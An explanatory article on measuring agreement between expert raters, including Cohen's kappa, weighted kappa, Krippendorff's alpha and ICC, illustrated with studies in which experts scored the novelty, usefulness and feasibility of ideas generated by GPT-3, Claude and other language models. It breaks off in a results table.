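# Agreement between expert raters of AI-generated text: Cohen's kappa and the judgement of novelty, usefulness and feasibility

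## How agreement between raters is measured

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same items the same scores or rank them alike. Research on AI-generated text depends heavily on it, because researchers have a language model write product concepts, research proposals, stories or reviews, ask experts in the field to score the texts, and treat those scores as the measurement. Cohen's kappa (κ) is one of the oldest and most common statistics for measuring how much such raters agree.

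If two experts score the same hundred AI-written ideas for novelty and mostly agree, their scores probably reflect something in the texts that a third expert would also find. If they mostly disagree, a small difference between the average scores of AI ideas and human ideas may depend on which experts were on the panel.

Novelty here is how new a text's idea is, usefulness is how well the idea serves its purpose, and feasibility is whether anyone could carry it out. An idea can easily do well on one criterion and poorly on another. A bicycle lock that messages its owner when someone cuts it is useful and feasible but no longer new, while a lock that rides the bicycle home by itself would be newer but much harder to build. Two experts can agree about one criterion and disagree about another, so an agreement figure means little unless the study ties it to a single criterion.

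Agreement is also different from correctness. Reliability is how consistent raters are with one another, while validity is whether the scores capture what the study set out to measure. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, regard reliability as necessary for validity but warn that it doesn't guarantee it, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two experts who both mistook unfamiliar vocabulary for a new idea would reach a high κ for novelty, but their scores would measure vocabulary. Low agreement needs equally careful interpretation. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement statistics for language research, traces it to vague instructions and poor training, but also to real ambiguity in the texts and to differences of interpretation that training shouldn't remove.

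All of these statistics assume that the experts worked separately. Artstein and Poesio cite a rule from Klaus Krippendorff, a methodologist of content analysis, that raters must score independently and follow written instructions that do not change during the scoring. Experts who discuss the hard cases break that rule. Longtime collaborators who know the study's aims are a less obvious problem, because they may agree for reasons that no outside panel could reproduce.

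### Cohen's kappa on a hundred ideas

Suppose the two experts rate each idea's novelty as 0 (not novel), 1 (somewhat novel) or 2 (very novel). The table below uses invented results, and each cell shows how many ideas received that pair of scores.

| | Expert B: 0 | Expert B: 1 | Expert B: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: 0** | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| **Expert A: 1** | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
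| **Expert A: 2** | 2 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 32 | 38 | 30 | 100 |

The experts gave the same score to the 20 + 20 + 15 = 55 ideas on the diagonal, so observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.55.

Some of those matches would have happened even if expert B had assigned 32 zeros, 38 ones and 30 twos at random, without reading the ideas. Expert A gave a 0 to 35% of the ideas and B to 32%, so on average both would give a 0 to 0.35 × 0.32 = 0.112 of them. For a score of 1 the product is 0.40 × 0.38 = 0.152, and for a score of 2 it is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The sum, 0.339, is the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, which is about 34 of the 100 ideas.

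This is why a bare percentage is hard to interpret. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a textbook example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects although their ratings are statistically independent. Chance agreement also depends on the number of points on the scale. Artstein and Poesio note that two people who pick categories evenly at random will agree, on average, on half the items when there are two categories and on a third when there are three. Percentages from a yes/no question and a seven-point scale are therefore not comparable.

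Jacob Cohen's solution, which he published in 1960 as *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, was to subtract the chance agreement and then divide by the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the hundred ideas this gives (0.55 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.211 / 0.661, or about 0.32. The experts agreed on about 21 more ideas than expected by chance, out of a possible 66. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

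"Chance" is a slightly misleading word for pₑ. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, notes that pₑ estimates the rate of lucky matches only if the raters guess on every item, guess at rates close to their overall score frequencies, and do so independently. Experts who read the ideas don't guess this way. pₑ is more safely treated as a baseline, the agreement that two raters with these score frequencies would reach if their scores did not depend on the ideas. When nearly all items receive the same score, this baseline can be very high, and κ then falls towards zero even if the raters nearly always agree.

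### Giving credit for near misses

The experts disagreed about 45 ideas. They were one point apart on 38 of these, and on only 7 one expert gave a 0 and the other a 2. Plain kappa treats both kinds of disagreement the same. This is reasonable for categories such as "noun" and "verb", but on an ordered scale it discards information about how far apart the ratings are.

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version in which each pair of scores carries a weight for how serious the disagreement is. The calculation runs on disagreement instead of agreement:

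weighted κ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average weight of the disagreements that occurred and Dₑ is the average expected by chance. With linear weights, a one-point gap on this scale has a weight of 0.5 and a two-point gap has a weight of 1. The observed disagreement is (38 × 0.5 + 7 × 1) / 100 = 0.26. Assigning the ratings at random would produce, on average, 47.6 one-point gaps and 18.5 two-point gaps, so the expected disagreement is 0.423. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.26/0.423, or about 0.39.

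Quadratic weights grow with the square of the distance between ratings, so a one-point gap has a weight of 0.25 and a two-point gap still has a weight of 1. Observed disagreement is then 0.165, expected disagreement is 0.304, and kappa is about 0.46.

The first and last figures come from the same scores. Kappa rose because the weights came to emphasize large disagreements, which these experts avoided better than small ones. They had 7 two-point gaps, compared with 18.5 expected by chance, and 38 one-point gaps, compared with 47.6 expected by chance.

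*Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations*, a study in which raters assessed cancer treatment advice from doctors and from a language model, used a more generous rule. It counted two scores on a five-point scale as agreeing if they were within one point of each other. Applying the same rule to the table above raises kappa to 0.62. A one-point tolerance is much looser on a three-point scale than on a five-point one, so the comparison is unfair to the study, but it shows how much kappa can depend on the analyst's choice. Comparing kappas across papers therefore requires knowing how each paper weighted disagreements.

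### Coefficients for larger panels and finer scales

**Fleiss' kappa** measures agreement among more than two raters who sort items into categories. For each item it takes the share of rater pairs who agree. If three experts give an idea 1, 1 and 2, one pair out of three agrees, and the idea contributes 0.33. The average over all items replaces pₒ, and the formula otherwise has the same form as Cohen's. Its main restriction, which James lists, is that every item needs the same number of ratings. Artstein and Poesio show that it extends Scott's π of 1955 rather than Cohen's kappa, because it computes chance agreement from the pooled scores of all raters instead of from each rater's own scores. The two approaches rarely differ by much, and the difference shrinks as the panel grows.

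**Krippendorff's alpha** (α) accepts any number of raters and allows missing scores, so it suits expert studies, where some experts often skip texts and the panel often changes from item to item. Like weighted kappa, it has the form 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, and the analyst supplies a rule for how far apart two scores are. On the hundred ideas, α is 0.32 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.46 if mismatches are weighted by the squared difference, so a report of α needs to name the rule. For two raters and unordered categories, α is close to Cohen's kappa but not equal to it, although James describes them as equivalent. Artstein and Poesio show that α in this case is nearly the same as Scott's π, with a correction for small samples. In the example, κ is 0.319, π is 0.318 and α is 0.322, which all round to 0.32.

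**The intraclass correlation** (ICC) is used for numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10 or averages of several questions. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. James distinguishes six common forms, which result from two choices. The first is how to treat the raters: each item may have its own random set, or the same raters may score every item and represent either a wider population of experts or only themselves. The second is whether the ICC describes a single rater or the average of the panel, which is more reliable whenever the raters share any signal. For the hundred ideas, the ICC is about 0.46 for one expert and 0.63 for the mean of the two. A paper that reports only "ICC = 0.63" omits the form, which readers need to interpret the figure. The cancer-advice study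 reports it well, specifying a two-way random-effects model, absolute agreement, and the mean of two ratings.

### Same scores or same ranking

"Absolute agreement" in that specification refers to a distinction that often causes confusion. Zegers (1991), in *Coefficients for Interrater Agreement*, explains it with two teachers who grade the same three papers on a ten-point scale where 6 is a pass. One gives 7, 8 and 9, and the other gives 2, 3 and 4.

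The ordinary correlation between the two teachers' grades is 1, because they put the papers in the same order with the same spacing. But they never give a paper the same grade, and Cohen's kappa is 0. The ICC is 1 in the form that measures consistency and about 0.07 in the form that measures absolute agreement. The teachers differ only in severity, a rater's tendency to score all items lower or higher than other raters do.

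Zegers argues that whether this counts as disagreement depends on what the grades are for. The teachers agree completely if the grades are used to award first, second and third prize, but they disagree about every student if the grades are used to decide who passes.

A company that plans to fund every AI-written idea scored above 7 out of 10 needs absolute agreement. A researcher who asks whether a model's ideas are better than people's can tolerate a severe expert if that expert scores both kinds of ideas, because the severity then lowers both averages equally. But if different experts score different ideas, and the most severe one happens to get most of the AI ideas, the AI average drops for reasons unrelated to the ideas themselves. A perfect rank correlation between the experts would not reveal this.

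### From numbers to words

Most papers attach an adjective to a kappa value such as 0.32, usually from one of two scales. Landis and Koch (1977) proposed the older, more lenient scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, and McHugh proposed the stricter one for health research.

| κ (Landis and Koch) | Label | κ (McHugh) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.00 | Poor | no band | |
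| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 0–0.20 | None |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 0.21–0.39 | Minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 0.40–0.59 | Weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 0.60–0.79 | Moderate |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 0.80–0.90 | Strong |
| | | above 0.90 | Almost perfect |

So the two experts' agreement about novelty is "fair" on one scale and "minimal" on the other. The word "moderate" is more confusing because it appears on both scales with different meanings. If a paper reports "moderate agreement" without a number or a scale, the kappa could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.79. One medical paper, *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, avoids this ambiguity by interpreting its kappas on both scales, and more studies could do the same.

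Neither set of cut-offs follows from the mathematics. Landis and Koch call their own divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patient records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. Their counts give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, no higher than the two imaginary experts' kappa for novelty.

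McHugh, who attributes the older bands to Cohen, objects that they let "substantial" cover too much error, since wrong readings on 40% of samples would be a disaster in a clinical laboratory. That is a fair reason to want a high standard in a laboratory, but McHugh moves too quickly between percentages and kappas. With the score frequencies in the table above, a κ of 0.61 would require 74% agreement, not 61%. McHugh also squares kappa to estimate the share of the data that is reliable, by analogy with a correlation coefficient. For the hundred ideas this gives 10%, which is strange when the two experts gave identical scores to 55 of them. A share of correct data also presupposes correct answers, which exist for blood samples but may not exist for whether a story idea is "somewhat novel" or "very novel".

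Content analysts use a third convention, which is stricter than the other two. Artstein and Poesio trace it to Krippendorff, who in 1980 treated values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, and later called even 0.8 a low standard. By this standard, a study with a κ of 0.32 has no usable scores. After reviewing a decade of practice, Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art".

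The label also depends on the choice of coefficient. The cancer-advice study uses a separate scale for its ICC, from Koo and Li, where values under 0.5 are "poor" and values from 0.5 to 0.75 are "moderate". For the hundred ideas, the same scores give a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.46, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and a single-rater ICC of 0.46, which is "poor" on Koo and Li's.

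Sampling error makes the labels even less certain. McHugh gives an approximate standard error for kappa, the square root of pₒ(1 − pₒ) / [n(1 − pₑ)²], where n is the number of items. For the hundred ideas it is about 0.075, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.47, which covers "slight", "fair" and "moderate" on the older scale. With 30 ideas, the minimum that McHugh recommends, and the same pattern of scores, the interval would run from 0.05 to 0.59. Many expert studies are small because experts are expensive, so a difference between a kappa of 0.25 in one and 0.40 in another may well be noise. Showing that kappa is above zero does not help much either. Cohen called that result trivial in 1960, because anyone who measures something expects far more agreement than that from raters.

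Current advice has moved away from universal cut-offs. James reports that Wong and colleagues proposed in 2021 to judge an agreement figure against replications of the same task, because they considered fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective work. James also asks researchers to match the coefficient to the type of data and the number of raters, to give a confidence interval, and to disclose missing scores, uneven score frequencies, and the raters' background and training. A study should also show how widely scores vary on each item, so that readers can see whether the raters disagreed on a few texts or on all of them. McHugh recommends printing the raw percentage agreement next to kappa. James cautions that subjective qualities such as humour and creativity may still require methods beyond the standard coefficients.

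## Two design experts rating GPT-3 product concepts

An early and typical case comes from engineering design, where designers gather many rough solutions to a problem for inspiration. In *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models*, Ma, McComb and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could supply such solutions as well as people.

The human solutions came from an earlier project, which had collected them from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team took 12 design problems from that project, with 100 crowdsourced solutions to each, and asked GPT-3 for another 100 per problem. The experts scored only the 600 solutions to three of the problems: a lightweight exercise device for travellers, a new way to measure the passage of time, and a device that spreads a light coating of powder over a surface. In a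 first look, these three had drawn longer answers, which gave the experts more detail to judge.

Both experts specialized in design theory and methodology and trained for the task. They scored each solution 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria. The paper describes what 0 and 2 mean for each criterion, but not 1.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The technology to build it does not exist | Someone could build it as described |
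| Novelty | Copied from a common or existing solution | New and unique |
| Usefulness | Completely off-topic | Helpful for the problem posed |

The paper prints six scored solutions, of which these are five:

| Solution | Source | Feasibility | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread powder from a weed-killer or bug-spray container | Crowd | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Exercise with two balloons filled from a hotel tap and joined by a telescoping bar | Crowd | 0 | 1 | 2 |
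| Keep a dog in the yard with a leash on an overhead line (for the time-measuring problem) | Crowd | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tell the time from a digital clock with cubes that spin as the hours pass | GPT-3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spread powder from a wall-mounted dispenser shaped like a bird cage, with a motorized rotor | GPT-3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The dog leash has strange scores. It doesn't measure time, so the 0 for usefulness is right. But it needs only existing technology, and overhead dog runs are an ordinary product, so a rater who took the scales literally would give it 2 for feasibility and 0 for novelty. The printed scores make sense only if feasibility meant "feasible as a way to measure time" and novelty meant "unlike the other answers". Two careful experts who read the scales in these different ways would give scores at opposite ends of the scale for both feasibility and novelty.

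The definition of novelty made this kind of split likely because it covered both uniqueness among existing designs and uniqueness within the whole set of generated solutions. GPT-3 often repeated a solution with a few changed adjectives or features, so a concept could be unlike anything on the market but very similar to others in the set.

### Eighteen kappas

The authors calculated Cohen's kappa separately for each combination of problem, source and criterion, which gives 18 values (3 problems × 2 sources × 3 criteria). Four were above 0.41 and the other 14 were above 0.21. The paper calls these levels moderate and fair, which matches Landis and Koch's scale, but in the next sentence it calls the agreement "minimal to weak", which fits McHugh's stricter scale. It doesn't list the 18 values or identify the four combinations with higher kappas, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed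 more about feasibility than about novelty.

These figures probably make the method look more reliable than it is. The authors considered a fourth criterion, quality, but dropped it because evaluators often disagreed about it and because it had been the least reliable measure in the earlier crowdsourcing project. That was reasonable, but it means the 18 kappas cover only the criteria on which raters were most likely to agree, and only the problems with the most detailed answers.

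The paper is also inconsistent about how many solutions both experts scored. Its methods section gives 20 for each combination of problem and source, or 120 in total. Its results section gives 120 per problem, which would mean 60 per combination and 360 in total. The discrepancy matters because kappa estimates are very uncertain in small samples.

Suppose the experts gave the same score to 12 of 20 solutions, so that pₒ is 0.60, and that pₑ is 0.40. Then κ is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33. McHugh's approximate standard error is

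√[0.60 × 0.40 / (20 × 0.60²)] ≈ 0.18

and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.69. The same 20 solutions are therefore compatible with no agreement beyond chance and with "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. One extra match, 13 out of 20 instead of 12, would raise κ to 0.42 and change its label from "fair" to "moderate". The four better combinations may have been better by a single solution each.

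With 60 solutions, the interval narrows to between 0.13 and 0.54, which still covers three labels. To narrow it to 0.10 on either side, both experts would need to score about 256 solutions, but each combination had only 100.

All 18 values were above 0.21, which would be very unlikely if the experts had shared no view of the solutions. The absence of lower values is even a little surprising. If the true κ was 0.33 everywhere, pₑ stayed at 0.40 and each value came from 20 solutions, sampling error alone should have put about four values below 0.21 and about seven above 0.41. With 60 solutions, the expected numbers are about two and five, which are closer to the reported zero and four. This rough calculation therefore favours the larger subsample.

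### What the authors concluded

Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the low agreement was a limitation of expert ratings, but used them because the trends matched their computer measurements. On average, GPT-3's solutions scored higher for feasibility and usefulness, while the crowdsourced solutions scored higher for novelty. These differences held for all three problems, with p below 0.01 in every comparison.

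These claims are about averages, which are less affected by noisy ratings because errors in individual scores partly cancel out. Claims about a particular solution are much less reliable. A designer who used one expert's scores to pick the ten most novel powder spreaders might get a rather different ten using the other expert's scores. The paper's remark that crowdsourced solutions varied more than GPT-3's also depends on individual scores, since some of the variation is rating error. Scores also have less room to vary when their average is near the end of a three-point scale.

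An error shared by all the ratings can skew the averages even when the p-value is low. For example, the lowest score on the usefulness scale was for off-topic answers, which crowdworkers sometimes gave and GPT-3 seldom did. Part of GPT-3's lead in usefulness therefore comes from staying on topic more often. The paper gives much the same explanation.

The paper also does not describe any step to hide the source of a solution from the experts. The GPT-3 examples it prints still carry their list numbers, and the authors found GPT-3's solutions shorter and less detailed overall. If the experts saw the texts in this form, they could have guessed where many came from, and an expert who expected a machine to copy existing products might have given its solutions lower novelty scores. If only a subsample had two scores, each remaining solution was scored by one expert. The paper does not say whether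 solutions from both sources were divided evenly between the experts, and an uneven split could bias the comparison if one expert scored more severely than the other.

The computer measurements are weaker support than they seem. The researchers converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the volume each set of solutions occupied. Across all 12 problems, the human sets were larger on average (0.294 against 0.259). But for the exercise device, one of the three problems the experts scored, GPT-3's set was larger (0.324 against 0.249). The measure also describes how varied a set is, not how novel any one idea is, and the researchers knew of no computer measure for usefulness or feasibility.

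A larger panel gave better support for the novelty result. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), online raters without special expertise judged the novelty of product ideas, with 20 ratings per idea. Human ideas averaged 40.6% of the maximum score, and ideas from GPT-4 when it had seen no examples averaged 36.7%. The gap is small but in the same direction, and the analysis allowed for differences between raters.

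Ma and colleagues recommended that future studies use a finer rubric that accounted for the thin descriptions GPT-3 tended to write. They also suggested testing directly whether designers who see the solutions produce better ones. In their next study, *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, Ma, Grandi and colleagues (2026) instead generated 4,000 solutions with GPT-4 and compared them with human ones by computer alone. They explain that the lack of detail in the earlier solutions had made it hard for experts to evaluate them on all three criteria. The human sets were consistently more diverse. The computer comparison avoids disagreement between raters but doesn't measure usefulness or feasibility.

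### Expert ratings in later design studies

Other design researchers kept using experts, and several of them report much higher agreement. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of statistic.

Zhang, Han and Ahmed-Kristensen (2025), in *Exploring the use of LLMs to evaluate design creativity*, had two design experts score 78 ideas for holding hot drinks, 41 of them by ChatGPT-4, on a seven-point scale. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 for novelty and 0.92 for usefulness. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, estimates the reliability of the raters' combined score and ignores whether one rater scores consistently higher than the other. The standard conversion to a single rater gives about 0.67 for novelty and 0.85 for usefulness, still well above what the GPT-3 study's kappas suggest. The experts then discussed and adjusted their scores until they agreed, and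 the study used the agreed scores to judge ten language models as raters.

Agreement on novelty was lower in Kokate and Onkar's (2026) *Analogical reasoning with large language models*. Design students developed ideas with or without a tool that used a language model to suggest analogies. Designers with more than ten years' experience then scored 36 of the ideas in two sets of 18, with three designers per set. Cronbach's alpha for novelty was 0.63 in one set and 0.72 in the other, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.36 and 0.46 for a single designer. The tool raised average novelty from 2.21 to 3.31 on a five-point scale but made no significant difference to quality, a single score covering feasibility, practicality and usefulness. The paper reports alpha only for novelty, so unreliable quality scores could have hidden a real difference.

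Five professional designers reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.66 in *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025). They scored 40 solutions by novice designers who had worked with ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney, both or neither. Each designer gave 200 scores in about half an hour, or one every nine seconds, which suggests that they relied on quick overall impressions. The average also combines very different questions, since the designers rated cost and usability as well as novelty.

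The highest figure, a κ of 0.87, comes from *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026), in which two experts sorted mascot sketches into groups of similar ones. Participants had drawn the sketches after looking at AI-generated images. The researchers calculated each sketch's originality from how many other participants had sketches in the same group, so the experts did not rate originality themselves. People may well agree more easily that two mascots look alike than that one of them is new.

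A large panel can also look reliable when its individual members are not. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans* (2026), which covers product ideas from people and language models, repeatedly split each idea's raters into two halves and compared the halves' averages. After adjustment for panel size, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.81 for originality and 0.80 for feasibility.

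Studies can describe similar kappa values in opposite ways. In *TO-Agents* (2026), people rated structures designed by AI agents. Kappas between pairs of human raters were 0.24 to 0.58 in one set and 0.22 to 0.32 in the other, about the range that the GPT-3 study calls minimal to weak. *TO-Agents* describes the agreement as strong. There is some basis for this, since at least 80% of the scores in each set were within one point of each other.

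The largest of these studies, *AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models could rate sketches as experts do. It first measured how well two experts agreed when rating hand-drawn milk frothers on six-point scales. On about 875 sketches, their weighted kappa for creativity was 0.24, even with quadratic weights. Setting aside 50 sketches with matching scores lowered the figure a little, but the sample is too large for sampling error to explain a value this low. Of the four criteria, the experts agreed most on usefulness. Since people drew every sketch, experts' difficulty in agreeing about creativity is not limited to AI output. The low figure also makes "expert-level" an easy standard to meet, since an AI judge built on OpenAI's o3 model also reached 0.24 with one of the experts.

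Three experts rated a second set of sketches, which showed smartphone holders. Edwards and colleagues found weighted kappas for uniqueness of 0.36, 0.42 and 0.66, depending on the pair. The first expert scored about 0.8 points lower than the other two on average, which explains some of the disagreement, but also ranked the designs differently. The other two had the kappa of 0.66, so a study with only those two raters would have reported "substantial" agreement about the same sketches.

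## Seventy-nine researchers reviewing AI and human research ideas

Most of the design studies used two to five experts. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 79 researchers to review ideas in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

Each idea was for a new prompting method, a way of wording or ordering the instructions for a language model, on one of seven topics such as coding, safety or mathematics. There were three sets of 49 ideas. For the first set, 49 researchers each wrote one idea within ten days. For the second, a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from mid-2024, searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. For the third, the first author picked the best ideas from the same output by hand. The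 two AI sets shared 17 ideas.

Si and colleagues tried to hide where each idea came from, partly by having a language model rewrite every idea in the same format and style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time. Length may still have been a cue, since the AI ideas averaged about 1,190 words and the human ideas about 900.

The reviewers, mostly PhD students, wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each. Every idea received two to four reviews. Each reviewer scored two to seven ideas, including at least one from a person and one from the AI, but never their own or one from their own institution. They gave scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. Expected effectiveness, meaning how likely the method was to beat existing ones, was the closest criterion to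 usefulness, which had no score of its own.

The review form defined at least six of the ten points on each scale. A 5 for novelty meant the idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant it probably differed enough. Feasibility meant that a typical PhD student could carry out the project in one to two months with limited computing power. These definitions are much more specific than the GPT-3 study's 0–2 scales, so vague scales are less likely to explain any disagreement here.

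### An agreement test for reviewers who share few ideas

Cohen's kappa requires two raters who have scored many of the same items. Seventy-nine reviewers form 3,081 possible pairs, but the 98 ideas in the human set and the first AI set had only 163 pairs of reviews of the same idea. So the vast majority of reviewer pairs never scored an idea in common, and those that did usually shared just one.

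Si and colleagues avoided Krippendorff's alpha for the same reason, which was too cautious, since alpha allows the panel to change from idea to idea. The team instead used a split-half test:

1. They randomly divided each idea's reviewers into two groups.
2. They ranked the ideas by the first group's scores and kept only the top quarter and the bottom quarter.
3. They checked whether the second group's scores put each of these ideas on the same side. For language models acting as judges, the dividing line was the median score, and the human test presumably worked the same way.
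4. They averaged the success rates for the top and bottom quarters, a measure called balanced accuracy.
5. They repeated this for 20 random splits and averaged the results.

The reviewers reached 56.1% agreement, compared with the 50% that random scores would give. With 100 ideas, the test would use the 25 that the first group rated best and the 25 it rated worst. The second group would put about 28 of those 50 on the same side as the first group, compared with 25 by guessing.

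Even that small advantage is uncertain. There were about 130 different ideas, so each split tested about 65 of them, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Averaging over 20 splits lowers the error only somewhat, because every split reuses the same reviews.

For comparison, Si and colleagues ran the same test on about 1,200 papers on language models submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and found 71.9% agreement. For NeurIPS 2021, another large conference in the field, they give 66.0%, based on an experiment in which two committees independently judged the same submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the organizers' account, describes the experiment as a variant of one from 2014 and reports a high level of noise. According to *APRES* (2026), the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and a rerun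 would have replaced about half of the accepted ones.

The NeurIPS figure is not quite comparable with 56.1%. *The AI Scientist* (2024), a paper on automated research, includes the calculation and gives human reviewers a false negative rate of 52% and a false positive rate of 17%. If one committee's decisions are treated as correct, the other accepted 48% of the papers the first accepted and rejected 83% of those it rejected, an average of about 66%. This covers every paper, including borderline cases. The test of the ideas left out the middle half, which should have made agreement easier, so the true gap may be wider than ten points. But a committee combines several people's opinions, while half of an idea's reviewers was often one person.

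The same error rates and the 73% raw agreement in *The AI Scientist* imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.32 for the two committees, so experts who judge finished papers don't agree very closely either.

Si and colleagues think agreement was lower for ideas because reviewers had no experimental results to judge. That is plausible, but another weakness of the ICLR comparison is that final ICLR scores are not independent. Reviewers can read one another's reviews and change their scores during discussion.

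### How far apart the scores were

Two later papers reanalysed the 228 reviews of the 98 ideas. *Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the novelty scores of each pair of reviewers who had read the same idea. The right-hand column below gives a rough estimate of the results if the paired scores were unrelated, based on a bell curve with the same spread as the study's scores.

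| | Two reviewers of the same idea | Unrelated scores (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.6% | 15% |
| Within one point | 49.1% | 44% |
| Average gap | 1.80 points | 2.1 points |

Two reviewers' scores for the same idea were only slightly closer together than scores for different ideas. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.236 with ordinal distances and 0.258 with squared differences, both "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

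Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, split each idea's reviewers into two groups 2,000 times and correlated the groups' average scores. The mean correlation was 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. Since 67 of the 98 ideas had only two reviewers, this usually compared one reviewer with another. They estimate that the average score from all of an idea's reviewers has a reliability of 0.415 for novelty (95% interval 0.113 to 0.605) and 0.219 for feasibility (−0.172 to 0.472).

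Reviewers agreed less about feasibility, although it seems the more factual question. However, the intervals overlap heavily, and a statistical model in the original study suggests little difference between the criteria. The model separates variation between ideas from variation between reviewers. For novelty, the variance was 0.41 between ideas and 0.80 between reviewers, out of a total of about 3.0 within each set of ideas. Real differences between ideas therefore made up about 14% of the variation, and differences in reviewers' severity about 27%. Most of the remaining 60% or so was random error or one reviewer's particular reaction to one idea. For feasibility, the shares were similar, at about 14%, 30% and 56%.

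Correcting for how strict each reviewer usually is would therefore help, but most of the disagreement would remain. It would still be hard to predict one reviewer's opinion of a particular idea from another's.

### Why the novelty result held

The main finding was that reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones (5.64 versus 4.84). Si and colleagues tested this in several ways because each way of counting the data has a different weakness. The table shows the results for the first AI set.

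| What counts as one data point | Number | AI lead in novelty | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review | 109 AI, 119 human | 0.80 | below 0.01 |
| An idea (average of its reviews) | 49 AI, 49 human | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| A reviewer (AI average minus human average) | 70 | 0.94 | below 0.01 |
| A review, with a model that adjusts for idea, reviewer and topic | 109 AI, 119 human | 0.76 | 0.02 |

Counting every review separately overstates the evidence because two reviews of the same idea are not independent. Averaging the scores for each idea solves this but doesn't adjust for how harshly each reviewer scores. The test by reviewer makes that adjustment by comparing each person's scores for AI ideas with their scores for human ideas. The result also held for the hand-picked AI ideas, which scored 0.86 to 0.97 points higher than the human ideas, depending on the test.

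The finding can be sound even though reviewers disagreed about individual ideas. Individual novelty scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, more than twice the AI ideas' lead of 0.8. If one review of an AI idea and one review of a human idea were picked at random, the AI idea would have the higher score only about 63% of the time, ignoring ties. But each average came from more than 100 reviews, so the standard error of the difference between the averages was only about 0.24, and the lead was more than three times that.

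*Ideation Arena* (2026) found a similar contrast in more than 6,000 expert votes on pairs of AI research ideas. Experts who compared the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, but the ranking of the AI systems that produced the ideas barely changed when the researchers repeatedly dropped half of the experts at random (average rank correlation 0.98).

More reviews would not remove an error that most reviewers shared, such as mistaking unfamiliar vocabulary for a new idea. The program's raw output included names such as "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition", and the instructions for rewriting the ideas prohibited renaming any method. Such names may have raised some ideas' scores.

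The comparison is also with experts' ordinary ideas rather than their best ones. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

The feasibility scores were too noisy to rule out a meaningful disadvantage for the AI ideas. The AI ideas scored slightly lower than the human ideas, at 6.34 against 6.61, and the difference was not significant in any of the tests. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.8 points in favour of the human ideas to 0.2 in favour of the AI ideas.

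### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested the ideas in practice by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics, and the team then assigned each of them an idea at random without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the core method.

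Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code, four or five per project. The criteria were similar, but reviewers now judged effectiveness from the measured results instead of predicting it. The new form had no feasibility score, so the follow-up can't directly show whether the earlier feasibility scores were accurate.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
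|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
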